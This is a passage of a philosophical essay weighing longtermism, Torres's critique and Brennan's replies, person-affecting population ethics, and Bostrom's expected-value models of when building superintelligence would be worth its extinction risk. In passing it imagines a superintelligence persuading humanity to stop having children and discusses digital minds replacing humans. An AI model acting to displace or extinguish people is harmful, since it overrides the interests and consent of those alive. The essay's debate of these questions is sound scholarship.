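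Wanting posthumans to exist doesn't require wanting humans gone, however. Torres accepts this distinction, calling the two positions the "coexistence view" and the "replacement view", but thinks coexistence is implausible in practice, because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans could put to other purposes. That is a prediction, and people who reject it aren't thereby in favour of human extinction. Even if Torres is right, those who sincerely want both kinds of being to exist would be more accurately described as "reckless" than as "pro-extinctionist".

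The prediction itself is uncertain. The Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a spacefaring civilisation could leave the planet to its present inhabitants and still have almost all of that light available. But humans have driven many species to extinction when sparing them would have required little sacrifice.

On the Total view, even half a billionth of a star is too much to leave to us if digital minds could get more wellbeing from the same energy. Someone who holds that view consistently and has no other values should prefer posthumans to take over our share. The label therefore fits strict total utilitarians who expect digital minds to be more efficient, and the 2025 paper hints at this in a footnote. It also fits anyone who openly welcomes replacement. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition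 for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). Torres notes that many people took him to mean that machines should replace us.

Torres also reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky wondered whether we are "too sad in some ways" to keep around, and compared continuing biological humanity in a posthuman world to deliberately having a disabled child. The missing perspectives could change the argument here, because many disabled people judge their own lives to be good and attribute much of the hardship in them to how other people have built the world. If they are right, the comparison gives no reason to end either kind of life.

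### What a large enough prize would excuse

The expected value of an action is the value of each possible result times its probability, added together. Greaves and MacAskill apply this to extinction. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, they write, lowering the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. One millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, so the sum is:

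10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶

In Current Affairs, Torres imagines the two philosophers choosing between two buttons. One would save a million living people, and the other would make that tiny difference to the chance that the 10¹⁴ future people will ever exist. Their own reasoning would require them to flip a coin, but Torres hopes that the reader wouldn't.

In a passage that Torres quoted in *Aeon*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish statistician otherwise sympathetic to longtermism, described how a government might use such a calculation. In his example, the head of the CIA tells the US president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who accepted Bostrom's argument might conclude that it was worth killing everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

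Germany has about 84 million inhabitants. If the president counts only people now alive, removing the threat saves 8,300 lives in expectation, far fewer than the attack would kill. If he adds 10¹⁴ future people, it saves 100 million. This result doesn't depend on posthumans, since Sagan's 500 trillion Earthbound descendants would raise the figure to 500 million. The scenario is therefore an objection to maximising expected lives without any limit on what one may do to people, and it applies equally to a maximiser with modest hopes for the future.

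One answer is that the president overlooks the danger that a nuclear attack on Germany could start a wider war, and that it would probably raise the risk of extinction by far more than one in a million. This is true, but it makes the wrongness of killing 84 million people depend on a forecast. Longtermists do better to say that some acts are forbidden whatever their expected benefits. Torres acknowledges that some longtermists have proposed such constraints, but adds that Bostrom has argued for keeping preemptive violence and global surveillance available as options.

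Philosophers illustrate the problem of fanaticism with a case known as Pascal's mugging. In the version Truthdig published, a mugger threatens to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe unless you give him $5. You can't be certain that he is lying, and however unlikely you think his threat is, he can name enough victims to make paying the better bet. Torres uses the case against anyone who concedes that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone but says that the stakes outweigh the low probability. By that reasoning, you should never sneeze again if someone warns you that your next sneeze will blow up the universe.

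Brennan replies that effective altruists don't follow such arguments in practice. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has consistently advised against taking harmful jobs, and large funders divide their money between present and future people. Some people who work on preventing engineered pandemics give a fifth of their income to buy malaria nets. Sam Bankman-Fried committed an enormous fraud, but the movement condemned it. Brennan reports that members talk of "getting off the crazy train" when an argument leads to a monstrous conclusion, and admits that nobody has found a principled way to decide when to do so.

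This is good evidence that most effective altruists are decent people with ordinary scruples, but weaker evidence that their theory is safe, because they stay decent partly by declining to follow it. Häggström was also worried about a president, and few of Brennan's examples have that kind of power.

Torres gives a more troubling example, in which someone on Twitter asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He answered that enough people should survive to form a viable reproductive population, since then there would be "still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Brennan defends Yudkowsky's proposed treaty, which would permit strikes on countries that break it, by pointing out that policymakers have weighed other dangers against the risk of nuclear war since 1945. But governments usually weigh those dangers to protect people who are alive, whereas Yudkowsky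 based the acceptable number of deaths on whether the survivors' descendants could still reach the stars.

Brennan's next point is harder for Torres to answer. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan can't see how anyone would enforce it without some threat of force. If Brennan is right, a permanent ban also risks war, and its supporters would have to say how much risk they accept.

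Torres's other evidence is mostly quotations, and their fairness is disputed. Torres quotes Bostrom's statement that a disaster which destroyed global civilisation, but from which humanity could recover, would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that Torres had left out the next sentence, where Bostrom says that perhaps we should simply view both such a disaster and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Balwit also pointed out that Torres had quoted Bostrom as making existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" without the opening words of the sentence, which restrict the claim to standard utilitarians.

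Torres reprinted much of Balwit's reply with comments. Some were about Balwit, who was defending her boss, but that has no bearing on whether the missing words are in the original. Torres's substantive answer is that the phrase "unimaginably bad" has almost no influence on Bostrom's arguments, while the priority he gives to existential risk has a great deal. Torres also says the criticism was always aimed at the view Bostrom sets out, whether or not he holds it.

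Balwit is right about the quotations. The *Current Affairs* essay makes Bostrom seem indifferent to the deaths of billions, but the sentence Torres left out shows that he isn't. Torres is still right that restoring it doesn't change the utilitarian argument's priorities. Someone who follows that argument will still spend limited money on existential risk first.

Balwit and Torres also disagree about the philosopher Nick Beckstead's claim, in his doctoral thesis, that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. Balwit explains that Beckstead, who gave money to fight global poverty as a student, meant knock-on effects such as innovation and thought all lives equal in themselves. Torres accepts that he meant this but replies that a theory that implies such a claim is wrong even if nobody acts on it.

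The more likely harm is neglect of present problems. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, argues that longtermism diverts attention from current misery and succeeds because it is compatible with the economic arrangements that cause that misery. Torres's main example is climate change. Ord gives it a lower priority than AI because he puts its chance of causing an existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for AI.

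Brennan answers that caring about the distant future makes climate change more urgent, and that a longtermist should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes if the only existential risk were the 1 in 1,000 that Ord assigns to climate change. This account is only partly right to trace the disagreement between Torres and the longtermists to how dangerous AI is, because someone who cares equally about each living person would also give great weight to the millions whom climate change may kill or displace even if it doesn't threaten the species.

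### What stopping would cost

Brennan turns the charge of sacrificing living people back on Torres. In *Aeon*, Torres wrote that the answer to technological danger was "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and in another article called for an end to economic growth and to attempts to control nature. To show what this would mean, Brennan notes that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, while 96 percent do now. Many disabled people would die without ventilators, and many premature babies without intensive care. Solar power has improved greatly since 2021, when Torres called for the halt, and engineers have yet to produce a clean cookstove that most families in poor countries want to buy.

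This is a decisive reply to a call to halt all innovation. A world that stopped inventing in 2021 would have kept its ventilators but given up every later treatment. If it also gave up controlling nature, it would lose the ventilators too. Brennan adds that Torres says little about the society that should replace ours beyond humility, lower birth rates and attunement to nature. Torres wrote in Truthdig that almost every imagined utopia leaves some people out. Without a neonatal ward, the villages with the kittens would also leave out newborns who need intensive care.

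Brennan allows that Torres may have meant only technologies that carry an outsized risk. The kitten passage supports this reading, because its villagers give up only what Torres calls "super-dangerous" technology. A ban on superintelligence alone would be narrower still. None of Brennan's examples needed superintelligence, so under such a ban doctors could still develop drugs and engineers could still work on solar panels and stoves.

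A narrow ban would lose the progress that superintelligence would have added. If Bostrom is right that superintelligence could cure ageing, that loss is very large, and it would fall mostly on people who are old or seriously ill now. Narrower AI tools might recover part of it, depending on which systems legislators banned. A ban that included the general models researchers already use would harm patients more than one that covered only much more capable systems. The patients who would die waiting for a cure are already alive, so their deaths count against the ban whatever one thinks about people who will never be born.

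## Is anyone worse off if those future people never exist?

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. If a permanent ban on superintelligence prevents 10⁵⁸ digital people from existing, then on this view it harms none of them. This is an objection to the premise that unrealised value counts as a loss, and it applies even if the posthuman future would have been wonderful.

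### Making happy people

Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) answers critics who thought that utilitarians must have as many children as possible, provided the children would be happy. Narveson read the utilitarian principle as saying that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. He imagines the king of Fervia announcing that the happiness of the Fervians will rise, because a city of very happy Martians is about to join the kingdom. The average goes up, but no Fervian becomes happier. Narveson thinks we make the same mistake if we count the birth of a happy child as an increase in happiness, since the child didn't exist before and so can't be happier than before.

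Narveson also argued that people break a duty only if they have failed someone. If Jones has no son, he isn't failing to make his son happy, but if the Smiths have a child they knew would be miserable, they have failed that child, whose suffering they could have prevented. So we can have a duty not to create a miserable person, but no duty to create someone just because they would be happy. Similarly, we ought to keep our promises, but we needn't make as many as possible. Narveson concluded that a universe with people in it is not in itself morally better than an empty one. *The Time Relative Account of Interests* quotes his slogan that he is "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

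Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, roughly the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject. Of four reasons why extinction might be wrong, she accepts that it would cause existing people pain or death and that it would traumatise them, but not that it would prevent millions of births or that it would end rational life and civilisation. By the same test, nobody could object to a ban on superintelligence on behalf of people who will never exist, though a patient waiting for a cure might object on her own behalf.

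In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object that Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick both assume that merely possible people cannot have claims on us. One way to resist this assumption is Derek Parfit's view that coming into existence can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. That seems right about a happy child who already exists. It is harder to see how she could have had a claim to be born, because if her parents had decided not to have her, no one would have existed to hold the claim.

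### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

Torres developed a framework for these disputes in *On the Extinction of Humanity*, a 2025 paper in *Synthese*, and applied it the same year to a superintelligence that kills everyone. The framework separates Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows, much as philosophers separate dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct is bad if it involves suffering or early death. On equivalence views, nothing else about extinction can be bad. On further-loss views, Being Extinct is also bad. On pro-extinctionist views, Being Extinct is better than continuing to exist.

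Suppose a catastrophe kills more and more people over a week. It gets worse with each death until nobody is left. At that point, an equivalence theorist thinks the badness levels off, a further-loss theorist thinks it jumps, and a pro-extinctionist thinks things improve. Now suppose a superintelligence uses honest argument to persuade everyone to stop having children, and the species dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist has nothing to regret. The Victorian utilitarian Sidgwick, however, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

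Torres identifies as an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications", but still wants strong measures against extinction because a catastrophe would involve suffering and death. Torres adds that people who knew the world was ending would feel a despair that other disasters don't cause. In a footnote, Torres expresses some sympathy for some further-loss views, including one called "humanism", and for the arguments for pro-extinctionism, but doesn't accept pro-extinctionism. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres 2025) also lists as a key concept the idea that catastrophes causing extinction differ in kind from those that don't. This is hard to reconcile with a pure equivalence view, on which they differ only in degree, unless the extra despair accounts for the difference.

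Torres doesn't apply the framework to a world that never builds superintelligence, but it is easy to extend. A ban on superintelligence kills nobody directly and humanity continues, so there is neither Going Extinct nor Being Extinct to evaluate. An equivalence theorist will therefore find no catastrophe, while a further-loss theorist may find an immense one, depending on which losses matter.

Many of the losses on Torres's list would not occur if humanity stayed on Earth and never built superintelligence. Some philosophers fear the end of art, friendship and jokes, or of the only beings in the universe who can act for moral reasons. Others fear that the dead would lose the last people who remember them. An Earthbound humanity would avoid these losses for as long as the planet could support it. It might fail to complete some projects, such as a full scientific theory of the universe. It would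 certainly forgo the vast numbers of future people that matter on the Total view and the enhanced lives transhumanists hope for. So Torres can regret the end of humanity for humanist reasons and consistently deny that forgoing superintelligence is a catastrophe.

### The last one percent

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the second also prevents everything the survivors' descendants would have done. Matthew Rendall reports an estimate that killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse".

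With 8.3 billion people alive, the first war kills 8.2 billion and the second kills 83 million more. If only deaths count, killing those 83 million is about a hundredth as bad as the first war. If they would have had the 500 trillion descendants that Sagan imagined, their deaths also prevent about 60,000 times as many lives as the first war ends. Torres can also count the last survivors' despair, but that could hardly make 83 million deaths worse than 8.2 billion. Anyone who shares Parfit's judgement therefore has a reason to reject the equivalence view.

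But sharing his judgement doesn't commit anyone to valuing the cosmic future so highly. On the Total view, going from Sagan's Earthbound future to one with 10⁵⁸ people adds about 2 × 10⁴³ times as much value as going from extinction to Sagan's future. Someone can be horrified at the end of humanity without believing anything like that, particularly if they are horrified at losing things an Earthbound humanity would keep. As Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, someone who is sure that our survival is good must still decide how good it is.

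### People who will exist anyway

Brennan defends concern for future people by comparing it to concern about climate change, whose harms fall mostly on people not yet born. If only people alive now mattered, there would be little reason to pay more for petrol to keep an island above water a century from now. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that future people don't count. But people will live on that island whatever we think about population ethics, and wanting them to have dry land gives us no reason to want more people to exist. Narveson's principle already covers the island's future residents, because it applies to whoever exists.

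Greaves and MacAskill argue that longtermism can hold without the Total view, but their argument has the same limit. They point out that we might improve the lives of people who will exist in any case, for instance by influencing how a future superintelligence treats them. That is a reason to build superintelligence carefully if anyone builds it, but it doesn't bear on whether a world without it has too few people.

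Climate change does cause trouble for person-affecting views in another way, which Parfit called the non-identity problem. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A major energy policy changes where people work and whom they meet, and after two centuries almost everyone alive may owe their existence to it. Suppose people in 2226 will live to 50 if we burn cheap fuel, and a different set of people will live to 80 if we switch to clean energy. The people who die at 50 have lives worth living and would never have existed under the other policy, so burning the fuel is better for us and not worse for any of them.

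McMahan writes in *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem* that "no sane person doubts" that we have moral reasons not to cause such conditions. If he is right, an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. That would undermine a reason Torres suggests for equivalence views, which is that Being Extinct can't be bad because nobody is left for it to harm. Narveson later returned to the subject partly because of Parfit's challenge.

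The problem still gives no reason to create extra people. In my example, the same number of people exist under both policies, so we can say it is worse if whoever exists has a shorter life, while staying neutral about how many people there are.

### Can adding a happy life be neutral?

That neutrality is difficult to maintain. The philosopher John Broome felt its appeal but argued against it, and MacAskill uses a version of his argument in *What We Owe the Future*. In the following example, the numbers measure how well each person's life goes:

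| Outcome | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | never exists |
| B | 50 | 5 |
| C | 50 | 8 |
| D | 49 | 8 |

If adding Bob to A leaves the world exactly as good as before, then B and C, which both include him, are each exactly as good as A. That would make B and C equally good, but C is better, because it is better for Bob and the same for Ann. So a defender of neutrality has to make the weaker claim that adding Bob makes the world neither better nor worse, but doesn't leave it exactly as good either.

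D seems better than B, because Bob gains three and Ann loses only one. If D were worse than A, B would be worse still, which contradicts neutrality. So D can't be worse than A, even though Ann has lost something and Bob's existence supposedly doesn't make up for any loss. Broome called this kind of neutrality greedy, because it cancels out Ann's loss. A defender can avoid this conclusion by letting the ranking of two outcomes depend on which other outcomes are available, but many philosophers think that is too much to accept.

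Unlike the climate comparison, Broome's argument bears on whether we have reason to create more people. It makes strict neutrality look untenable, but it doesn't establish how much a new happy life is worth.

A mixed view gives a moderate answer only if it caps the total weight of possible people. *The Time Relative Account of Interests* argues for a view on which there are reasons to create wellbeing whoever has it, and reasons to benefit a particular individual are sometimes stronger. But even if a new life counted for only a millionth as much as saving an existing one, the 10⁵⁸ possible people would still count for as much as 10⁵² existing ones, which is more than enough to settle every decision. Bostrom suggests treating the person-affecting stance as one caucus in a "moral parliament", which could limit the weight of possible people if each theory got a fixed share of the votes, however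 large the numbers involved.

Under Narveson's asymmetry between misery and happiness, if one in a million of the 10⁵⁸ lives were miserable, we would have 10⁵² reasons not to create that future and none to create it, so a ban would be positively good. But some of Sagan's 500 trillion people would be miserable too, so by the same reasoning it would be better if everyone voluntarily stopped having children. Torres holds the milder view that suffering counts for more than happiness, and rejects pro-extinctionism. Anyone who uses the stronger asymmetry against the cosmic future has to explain why it doesn't also count against the Earthbound one.

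### What people now alive could lose

Someone with a person-affecting view still has reason to care about superintelligence, because a ban might deprive living people of cures. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. Sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a loss he compared in scale to world poverty and disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. He also thought some of those people might live long enough to enjoy a spacefaring civilisation, and that it was unwarranted to put the chance below about 1 percent. Given that chance, they have a strong interest in speed, because they could die of old age while waiting for the technology to become safer.

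His 2026 paper on timing develops this idea. In a simplified version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,000 years with it, unless it kills everyone at once. If the probability of that is *x*, building it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,000 > 40

The two sides are equal at *x* = 0.96, so the gamble breaks even at a 96 percent chance of immediate death. Bostrom's limit is slightly higher, at 97 percent, because he uses an average lifespan of 1,400 years. People would live that long on average if their annual risk of death stayed at about 0.07 percent, as it is for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries.

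The result depends heavily on the 1,000-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the break-even risk would fall to 33 percent. If ordinary medicine and narrower AI tools could give people 200 years without superintelligence, the break-even risk would be 80 percent. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments from another source could make a much longer wait worthwhile.

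The calculation also treats a 1 in 25 chance of living 1,000 years as equal to 40 years for certain. Few people would trade the 40 years for that chance, and Bostrom notes that few would even accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. If the value of a lifespan rises with its square root, so that a life four times as long is worth twice as much, the break-even risk falls from 96 to 80 percent. Bostrom's milder adjustment for risk aversion would give about 91 percent.

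Discounting the future has a larger effect. If people value each year 3 percent less than the one before and face a constant risk of death, the figure falls to about 44 percent. (The effect is this large because a year of life five centuries away then counts for almost nothing.)

Some people also think nobody gains much from living beyond about 70. Bostrom replies that this intuition probably comes from the illness and loneliness of old age today. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

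Consent is a more serious problem. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, but unlike surgery, it would endanger everyone, including people who hadn't agreed to the risk. Someone with six months to live would gain expected years of life at almost any risk of death below certainty. A healthy child has much more to lose and could wait for better odds. Adding up their expected years conceals this conflict, and a contractualist would let the child reject the gamble even if it increased the total. Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, called the accelerationism he found in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent". Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

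His fuller models also allow for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, his basic formula gives an optimal delay of about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent, the delay is a little over nine years. Never launching becomes the best choice only when the risk is extremely high and hardly falls.

The loss to people now alive is large but bounded. If a ban deprived each of the 8.3 billion of them of 960 years, they would lose about 8 trillion years of life in total. The cosmic future would contain 10⁶⁰ years if each of its 10⁵⁸ people lived for a century, which is more than 10⁴⁷ times as much. Anyone who responds to the non-identity problem by counting whoever exists later must add the losses of Sagan's 500 trillion people, but the cosmic total is still more than 10⁴² times as large.

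The bound could fail if people now alive could use the universe's resources themselves. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that they might live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. To match the cosmic total, each would need about 10⁵⁰ years of subjective life, all of it as valuable as the first century. Elliott Thornley objects that person-affecting views can make our obligations depend on puzzles about personal identity. They do so here, because the loss is astronomical only if the being at the end of those years is still the person who was alive in 2026.

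Whether a ban is permanent also matters much less for people now alive than it does on the Total view. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, only about 29 percent of them would survive a fifty-year pause, so they would lose roughly 70 percent as much from the pause as from a permanent ban. On the Total view, the loss from the same pause is almost zero.
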